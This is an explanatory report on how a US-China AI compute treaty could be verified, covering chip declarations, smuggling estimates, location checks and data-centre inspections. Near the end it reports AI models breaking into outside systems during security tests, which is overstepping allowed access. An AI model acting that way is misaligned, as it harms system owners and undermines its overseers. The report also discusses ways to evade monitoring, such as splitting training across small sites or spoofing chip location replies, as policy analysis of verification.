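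Rented chips are even harder to trace. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says there are reasonably good estimates of the chips China physically has, but no figure for what its companies rent from foreign cloud providers. If the providers keep count, they don't publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot learn how China is using this compute without something like the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Washington could at least impose such a rule on American providers, while Beijing has no comparable way to find out what American developers rent.

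Large sites are also expensive. Epoch AI's typical figure is $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or about $1.4 billion for 45 megawatts and $14 million for 0.45 megawatts. A bank might well flag a $1.4 billion purchase, but a government could easily split a $14 million one among a few shell companies. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report to American regulators that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to seizures of more than $100 million. That case depended on the bank's legal duty to report to the US government, and China's state banks have no such duty to the US Treasury.

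People inside a project can reveal what photographs can't, such as which model the chips are training and who ordered it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments offer informants rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels. They draw on the example of the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information brings in. Three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. A Chinese engineer who told Washington about a secret laboratory would risk prison or worse, and no reward could fully make up for that. An informant might come forward in the first week or never. Some also invent what they report, as an Iraqi defector did before the 2003 war.

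Signals intelligence could also reveal a project's purpose if the people running it discuss it on a channel that others can intercept. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but also flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. Those sources may also become harder to meet, because counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where their handlers will operate. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use their own means of monitoring AI compute, so it evidently considers the present ones inadequate. The legality of spying on a treaty partner is also disputed.

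### Testing the other side's models

A government can test a rival's public models without permission, most easily open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cyber scale was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Testers can get results like this soon after a release.

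Tests of public models show only the least a developer can do, because companies keep stronger models to themselves. 机器之心 lists an internal Anthropic model from September that scored 181.8 on Anthropic's capability index, higher than anything the company had released by early December. Anyone testing only the public models that autumn was more than two months behind. A government that never meant to sell its model could keep it hidden for much longer.

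### Outside estimates of training compute

Outsiders can't determine a model's training compute from its score either, and their estimates of compute have been worse than their estimates of buildings. Kaplan noted on 4 December that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the 2026 models had stayed under 10²⁶ operations, many by a wide margin.

One of the estimators went back over the numbers the next day. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had worked backwards from what Anthropic charges and the profit it probably makes to the size of the model. The reply now suggests a smaller model and less text for each parameter. Put into the rule of thumb for pretraining, the old and new guesses give:

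| | Parameters used per token | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| New guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Each change looks small, but together they cut the answer by a factor of four, because a smaller model also needs less text. The new guess could also be wrong. Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶.

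An error of this size could lead a verifier to accuse a state that had kept its word. Suppose the United States and China had agreed on a compute cap of 10²⁶, and a Chinese laboratory released a model as good as Opus 4. An American analyst who trusted the old guess would conclude that China had used three times the permitted compute, when it might have stayed under the cap. When searching for secret projects, the same analyst would look for sites about four times too large.

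Nesov was estimating the compute behind a product with a published price, from a company that talks about its work. Outsiders depend heavily on this kind of disclosure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* could estimate OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents because OpenAI had disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Its estimate for Anthropic was less certain. A state breaking a treaty would not publish its prices or its power capacity.

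### Training spread over many sites

A cheating state could also divide a training run among many small sites. One hundred buildings with 320 H100s each would have the 32,000 chips needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and each building would draw only 0.45 megawatts. The run would still use about 97 gigawatt-hours in total, but the load on any single substation would not look unusual.

Slow connections between buildings would slow down ordinary pretraining, but newer methods let the chips at each site work alone for longer and then send the other sites a compressed update. These methods reduce training speed or model quality, and it is uncertain by how much at the frontier. If they work well, developers have less technical reason to build large, visible sites.

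MIRI still thinks a secret network would be caught. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a network of tens of thousands of nodes, each of which technicians have to visit for setup and maintenance. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would talk and that every site would stay hidden from foreign intelligence. This argument is convincing for a network that size, but less so for the 100 buildings above, which a small, carefully chosen team could look after. MIRI's treaty would forbid sites of 320 chips outside monitored facilities, but that wouldn't make them easier to see from orbit. MIRI also relies on the parties having gathered up and tracked nearly all existing chips, and on inspections when one side is suspicious, neither of which a verifier can do from outside.

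### Whether a large secret project would be found

Much of the recent argument concerns Plan A, a scenario in which governments agree to slow AI down. It assumes that a covert project might have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. With so little compute, the project would make slow progress. Plan A describes detection as very likely, but expresses less confidence in this than in its claim that better verification technology would eventually rule such projects out. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its model of covert projects a "current best guess".

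Others see Kaplan's disclosure as a reason for doubt. Plan A would make better training methods public, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already, and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter on the thread infers that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

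Nesov is less alarmed, because a secret project matters only if it has enough compute to build something dangerous. If Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and training methods have since become three times as efficient, a covert project would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, in a run drawing 45 megawatts. A good intelligence service would have a fair chance of finding that run if it were all in one place. Another threefold improvement would cut the power to 15 megawatts and reduce that chance.

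War on the Rocks describes the monitoring of training compute as "moderately transparent", since data centres and their power sources are visible, and that seems about right for large sites. How much this helps a verifier depends on how long the project lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, customs records and informants together give a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month. The chance of discovery is then 92 per cent over two years of building and training, but only 27 per cent over a 90-day training run, which is all the time a state needs if it already has the chips and a suitable building.

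## Declarations and counting chips

If a verifier can't find every data centre from outside, it can ask the other government for a list. A government that plans to cheat will leave sites off the list, so a declaration proves little by itself. But it makes later evidence much more useful. If Beijing had promised to declare all its large sites, a satellite image of an undeclared one would be evidence of a breach.

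### What a state would declare

No two governments exchange such lists for AI, but the proposals and the nuclear precedents give a fair idea of how an exchange would work. Each state would begin with a baseline declaration, on an agreed date, of every AI chip on its territory, giving its model, serial number, owner and building. The state would also list the buildings with their power supply and the chips its developers rent abroad. The chip's model matters because a total in H100-equivalents hides differences between chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with American export rules, has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the H200, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at answering users.

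Under the MIRI draft, a state would file a separate report before each large training run, with the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the number of operations. The report would go to a new technical body, which would share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues also want on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve each of these runs in writing.

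The lists would need regular updates. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Chips change hands far more often than missiles, so a chip treaty would probably need monthly lists.

The verifier would then compare the declared total with a total from other records:

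expected stock = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped.

The first figure comes from chipmakers' production records, and most of the others come from sales and customs records. If the expected stock is 1,000,000 chips and the state has declared 950,000, it has to account for the other 50,000.

Nvidia carried out a small version of this exercise in late 2025, when the US government asked it to audit Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese firms. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which the auditors found about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without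 saying how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether the other 50,000 chips went to China or sat in boxes, even though Nvidia had its own sales records and a cooperative customer.

Existing laws require AI developers to report to regulators about models and incidents, but none requires a national inventory of chips or a declaration to a rival government. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, along with summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment. An American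 company that sells in Europe does report to a foreign authority, but only as a condition of entering that market. A laboratory that kept its model at home would not have to report to the Commission.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that everything on it is true, and *complete*, meaning that nothing that belongs on it is missing. The difference became clear after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been checking the nuclear material that Iraq declared and had found it in order, while Iraq ran an undeclared weapons programme.

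Correctness is the easier property to check, because the verifier can test a random sample. Suppose that a state declares a million chips, and that a fraction *f* of them are missing or altered. An inspector picks a serial number at random and goes to look at the chip. The chance of finding nothing wrong is 1 − *f*, so after *n* checks

chance of finding at least one bad chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − *f*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 ÷ *f* checks. If 1 per cent of the chips are bad, the inspector needs about 300 checks, and if 0.1 per cent are bad, about 3,000. The size of the stock hardly affects the answer as long as it is much larger than the sample. With the chip speeds assumed earlier, the arithmetic for a million declared chips is:

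| Missing chips | Share of stock | What they could do | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3.2% | 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 93 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10²⁵ FLOP in 290 days | 3,000 |
| 320 | 0.032% | 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 9,400 |

A treaty with a high compute cap would therefore need few checks. Two superpowers could manage even 9,400, though the work would occupy a team of inspectors.

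The formula assumes that the checks are independent, and an inspector in a hurry could easily break that assumption. Chips usually come eight to a server, and a cheat would probably take whole servers. An inspector who opens 38 servers and counts all 304 chips inside has then made only 38 independent checks. The chance of catching a 1 per cent loss is 32 per cent, whereas 304 independent checks would probably be enough. Altered chips are harder to catch than missing ones. If an examination detects tampering only half the time, the inspector needs twice as many.

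Finding that chips are missing doesn't prove that the host is hiding them either. Chips burn out, and owners throw them away. If 2 per cent of a million chips failed each year, the host would have 20,000 legitimate absences to explain, and could claim that any hidden chips had failed too. The treaty would probably have to require owners to keep dead chips until an inspector had seen them.

Because the inspector draws serial numbers from the declared list, no sample can show whether that list is complete. Suppose the same state has another 32,000 chips in a converted factory that it never declared. An inspector who examined all one million declared chips would find every one in place and learn nothing about the factory. To find it, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the list, such as a satellite image, an informant or a maker's record of chips that nobody has declared.

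### How complete a count could be

Chipmakers' records are a promising way to count AI chips because so few companies make them. Epoch AI estimates that data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. If these companies shared their records, a verifier could count new chips quite accurately as they left the factory.

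Sales records could still list the wrong buyer. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's records would have shown the right number of chips but listed the front companies as the buyers. Most of TSMC's factories are also in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and would not accept as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, though outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

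Epoch AI estimates that makers had already sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with no treaty in place. New production will soon dwarf that stock, since Nvidia alone may add 23 million in 2026. Scher and colleagues are right that a treaty must still account for the older chips, though some people conclude that it could ignore them. The danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total, so a hidden cluster of 32,000 H100s is just as dangerous whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

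China's stock shows how far an outside count can go. ChinaTalk added up every source it could find in the spring of 2026, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
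| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague's separate estimate, based on the computing needs of China's AI models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk would be "shocked" if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. The range for smuggled chips alone spans about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, 36 times what a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations requires. If Beijing declared 2.5 million chips, Washington could not use this estimate to call the declaration false.

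China would have a similar problem with the United States, whose stock is much larger. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents if the world total was 20 million. Chinese analysts could roughly estimate the five companies' total from their financial reports, but an error of 1 per cent would leave 140,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

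### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its analysts collected cases from indictments and press investigations, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Their median guess for the share of smuggling that comes to light was 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounting for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, they estimated a total of about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Their combined median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

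Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly 90% of the chips in Epoch's list of diversions, so a single indictment can change the overall estimate. When American prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics provide a rough check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how countries record trade can also produce such gaps. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. They explain that China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server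 that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but they suspect that many are AI servers because those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. From their own supply-chain data, they believe that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be over a million H100s.

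Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators repeatedly pressed him for a number and did not get one, as McGuire (2026) complains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, so the testimony didn't narrow the estimates. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia now uses a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company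 could stop smuggling alone.

Smuggling would also make an honest declaration awkward. Selling these chips is legal inside China, but companies that declared them would be admitting to a supply route that American prosecutors are trying to close. Grunewald mentions financing documents in which Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, appears to rent banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. A company in that position would be reluctant to give Washington its chips' serial numbers, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by the baseline date. American politicians who have spent the autumn denouncing smugglers would find that hard to accept.

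### Chips that China makes itself

American sales records don't cover Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, but it would be enough for 27 training runs of 32,000 H100-equivalents each.

Analysts get to this number through memory. An AI chip needs memory that can feed it data quickly, usually high-bandwidth memory, and China is short of it. Epoch AI estimated how many Ascends each supply of memory could support:

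- 750,000 with a slower type of memory that China makes in quantity
- 430,000 with Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled, and memory that it smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China
- 80,000 more with smuggled memory

The total matches a figure that the Wall Street Journal reported for Huawei's plans. The method works while memory is scarce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2028. After that, a verifier would need production records from Huawei's suppliers, and presumably people inside the factories to confirm them. Granting this access would be a large concession for Beijing, which regards its chip industry as its answer to American export controls. But the access would be hard to leave out of a treaty, because Nvidia's records will probably account for a shrinking share of China's chips.

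### Registries and location checks

A baseline count goes out of date as soon as someone sells a server. A *chip registry* would record each chip's owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. The American think tank CNAS (2025) suggested a step towards one, in which companies would notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed owners several times.

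The registry also needs a way to learn that a chip has moved. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading proposal, which relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. If the round trip takes time *t*, then

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × *t* ÷ 2.

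A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds of the server's request must have come from less than 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

This works well for spotting a chip that has left the country. It is much less useful for a treaty between two states with large stocks of chips at home. Even a reply within a tenth of a millisecond shows only that the chip is within 15 kilometres, so a cheat could move it to the building next door undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracts it could use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. An owner can also unplug the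 chip from the network, and a missing reply might mean theft, a power cut or a broken cable.

The cost depends on how much checking the system includes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by another think tank, put a software-only system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and wants physical inspections to follow up suspicious replies. It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. Since one large data centre costs billions, money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

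In the United States, the Chip Security Act would introduce such checks. Negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December 2026. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, which could be a location check or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that periodic audits let a smuggler prepare, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)), which makes some kind of legislation more likely.

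The industry has fought the bill in public. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's engineers privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill rules out requiring any mechanism that could disable a chip.

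Chinese officials have reason to be unconvinced. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The bill also applies only to exports, so it would let Washington track Nvidia chips abroad but give Beijing no information about the far larger number in Virginia and Texas. It would not cover Huawei's chips. A treaty version would need the same checks on both sides, and probably servers and software that engineers from both countries had examined.

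### Moving chips to monitored sites

The alternative to tracking chips as they move is to keep them in a few places. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version that states could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Devices that report what a chip is computing could come later.

The MIRI draft would make this compulsory for all but the smallest groups of chips. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would be too many to keep outside a monitored site. The largest data centres could become monitored sites where they stand, so the disruption would fall mainly on universities and smaller companies. Moving 100,000 H100s from such owners would require about 140 megawatts of spare capacity elsewhere, and the owners would have to trust that their data would be safe in a shared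 building. A verifier is also most likely to miss these owners. C4ADS (2026), which uses public records to investigate smuggling, lists university purchases among the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

Scher and colleagues rule out a voluntary scheme because each side would assume the other was holding chips back. They propose that police and intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips. Each government could do this thoroughly at home, but only with difficulty in the other's territory. A state that expected a treaty could also set chips aside before the baseline date. The best protection against this is to start collecting sales and production records now, while companies still have them and nobody has much reason to falsify them.

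## Sending inspectors into data centres and laboratories

Even if a state has declared its chips accurately, the other side doesn't know what the chips are being used for. The most direct way to find out is to send inspectors. No treaty gives any state the right to inspect another's AI sites, so the best guide to such an inspection is what nuclear and chemical inspectors do.

### An inspection from notice to report

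Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations each, and an American team wants to visit a declared data centre in Hohhot. Under New START, a team of up to ten inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before landing at an agreed airport. It did not name the base it wanted to see until it had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of that base until the inspectors arrived.

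A similar freeze in Hohhot would keep the chips in the building, but the operator could still send evidence of a forbidden run out over the network. Copying a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes, and stopping a training job takes seconds. The treaty would therefore also have to protect records, perhaps by requiring the host to keep every job log for a year and treating any unexplained gap as a breach.

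The inspectors would probably be American officials. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties supplied the inspectors in 95 per cent of cases and international bodies in about 5 per cent. In the other treaties, international bodies supplied them in 47 per cent of cases. The team would need someone who can recognise a chip on sight, someone who can read the records of the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips), and good interpreters. The host may reject some members of the team. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

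Inside, the team would start from the host's inventory. Krawec (2026) suggests in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that operators list processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips, and file the list confidentially. After checking a sample of serial numbers, the inspectors would ask for the job records and compare them with the electricity meter readings. If the site used 97 gigawatt-hours over 90 days and the recorded jobs account for only 60, the host has to explain the other 37. The inspectors would probably leave with notes and totals, but not code or model weights. Hosts of nuclear inspections were just as careful about what left the site, and their escorts usually took any photographs at the inspectors' request.

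Inspectors can learn things from interviews that are missing from records, such as whether a job labelled "customer service" was really training a model. But people rarely speak freely in front of their own government. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists would talk to UN inspectors only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. A Chinese engineer would be just as wary, and an American one would want the company's lawyer present.

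Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals, which are tags that nobody can open without leaving visible damage. At a data centre they could seal the server lids and put a camera on the loading dock. The equipment works only while the host leaves it alone. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, and the agency later said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had built in the meantime.

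At the end of an inspection, the team writes a report of what it saw and records any disagreement with the host. Under New START, a commission of Americans and Russians then tried to settle these disagreements in private.

### Challenge visits and refusals

The Hohhot visit is a *routine* inspection, because the site is on China's list. A *challenge* inspection can go anywhere on a state's territory, declared or not, when another state suspects a violation. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can demand one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That delay matters more for a data centre, where four and a half days is ample time to wipe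 the disks, than for a chemical plant, where residues are hard to remove.

No state has demanded a challenge inspection. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017, but even then no state invoked the procedure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use it when the violator has a powerful patron, as Syria had in Russia. They suggest that under an AI treaty, an anomaly in the monitoring data, such as a jump in power use, should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help, provided the trigger isn't too sensitive. Power use at a busy data centre jumps for many innocent reasons, and each pointless visit exposes some of the host's secrets.

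A state can also refuse to let inspectors in, even after they have caught it making a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and in February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden the waste. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could not force entry, so it took the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

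### How well the precedents fit

| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | International staff | About 100 international staff | American and Russian officials |
| Scale | 3,000 verification activities a year at over 1,300 facilities | Declared stockpiles, and about 240 chemical plants in a normal year | Up to 18 visits a year by each side, 328 in all |
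| Result | Exposed North Korea's false declaration | Confirmed the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons by July 2023 | Checked both arsenals until March 2020 |

IAEA safeguards are suited to keeping a continuous account of a declared stock. But nuclear inspectors can rely on particles of enriched uranium, which cling to walls and equipment for years, so a cotton swab can show what happened in a room long after the owner has emptied it. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because a chip retains no comparable trace of the jobs it has run. The United States and China also have little experience of hosting inspectors, because as recognised nuclear-weapon states they accept the IAEA only at civilian sites they have volunteered.

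The chemical inspectors are used to private companies with trade secrets. They can set their instruments to report only chemicals on the treaty's list, so a manufacturer can show that it makes no nerve agent without revealing its other recipes. Such a list is harder to draw up for AI. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and two honest inspectors might well disagree.

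New START is the closest political precedent, because two rival powers inspected each other on equal terms. But its limits were easy to check. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design, and a neutron detector showed whether an object the host called non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. Inspectors can't count computing operations by walking around a data centre. The treaty's inspections were also fragile. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022 during the war in Ukraine, and none had taken place for nearly six years when the treaty expired.

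AI also changes faster than anything these inspectors have dealt with. The chemical treaty's 1997 rules largely still work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. Under a protocol written in 2024, just before reinforcement learning became a main source of progress, inspectors would have looked for long pretraining runs.

Two superpowers could afford to hire senior engineers as inspectors. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, a third of 1 per cent of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. Keeping inspectors from using what they learned in their next job would be harder than recruiting them. An engineer who has spent two years reading a rival's code is very valuable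 to a laboratory at home, and will still remember that code whatever the employment contract says.

### Whole-lab inspection

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long" (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think inspectors could start much sooner. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), they propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

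Inspecting a whole AI lab has a partial precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they watched every truck that left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But inspectors in an AI lab would read the equivalent of the factory's engineering drawings every day, which the inspectors at Votkinsk had no right to see.

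Inspectors could check commitments that can't be verified by counting chips. They could see which jobs use the most compute and ask whether those jobs are capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or read a reinforcement-learning dataset to see which skills it trains. Inspections come closer than any other method to verifying a ban on automated AI research.

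Choussat and Khoja say that none of this needs "a single new invention", since companies already log their experiments and often record employees' screens. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. After its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A hundred human inspectors reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 27 years for the full set and more than six months for the flagged ones.

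The logs exist, but they can only be searched with AI. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors direct the company's own AI agents or "trusted external AIs". Either would do for a company auditing itself. But a Chinese inspector has no reason to trust Claude's account of Anthropic's records, and Anthropic would be unlikely to let a Chinese model read everything. The two governments would need an AI reader that both had examined and neither could secretly influence, and nobody has built one. A search can also miss evidence even when the company is trying to find it. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that contained a fourth break-in. Employees came across the set in August while gathering material to share with METR.

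The host also writes the logs. A company evading its own government's rules would struggle to falsify the logs for long, since too many employees would notice. But a government that wanted to cheat could order selected staff to run jobs on machines that keep no records, or move the project to a site unknown to inspectors. Choussat and Khoja answer that chipmakers' records would let both sides "confidently measure" how many chips exist. That is plausible for new chips, but for older ones, ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for China is wide enough to hide many laboratories. The claim about technology therefore holds best when both governments want the slowdown and mainly fear their own companies.

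### What inspectors could take home

Choussat and Khoja also expect that letting inspectors read the logs would add little to the loss of secrets, because states can already steal most of them. Employees change jobs and talk, spies can bribe insiders, and hackers can get in through networks or suppliers.

Inspectors could learn far more than spies do. Spies get fragments, often late, and have to work out which of them matter. An inspector could read about every failed experiment, ask the researchers why it failed, and return with more questions. The company that is ahead would lose more from this exchange, and by most measures that company is American. An agreement to slow development would limit the damage, since the other side couldn't legally use what its inspectors had learned, but that side could use all of it as soon as the agreement collapsed.

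Laboratories also hold information more dangerous than trade secrets. Goldstein reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. The company had also reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. An inspector with access to logs from such work might find unpatched vulnerabilities that offer a way into networks. The US government would give up the treaty rather than allow that access.

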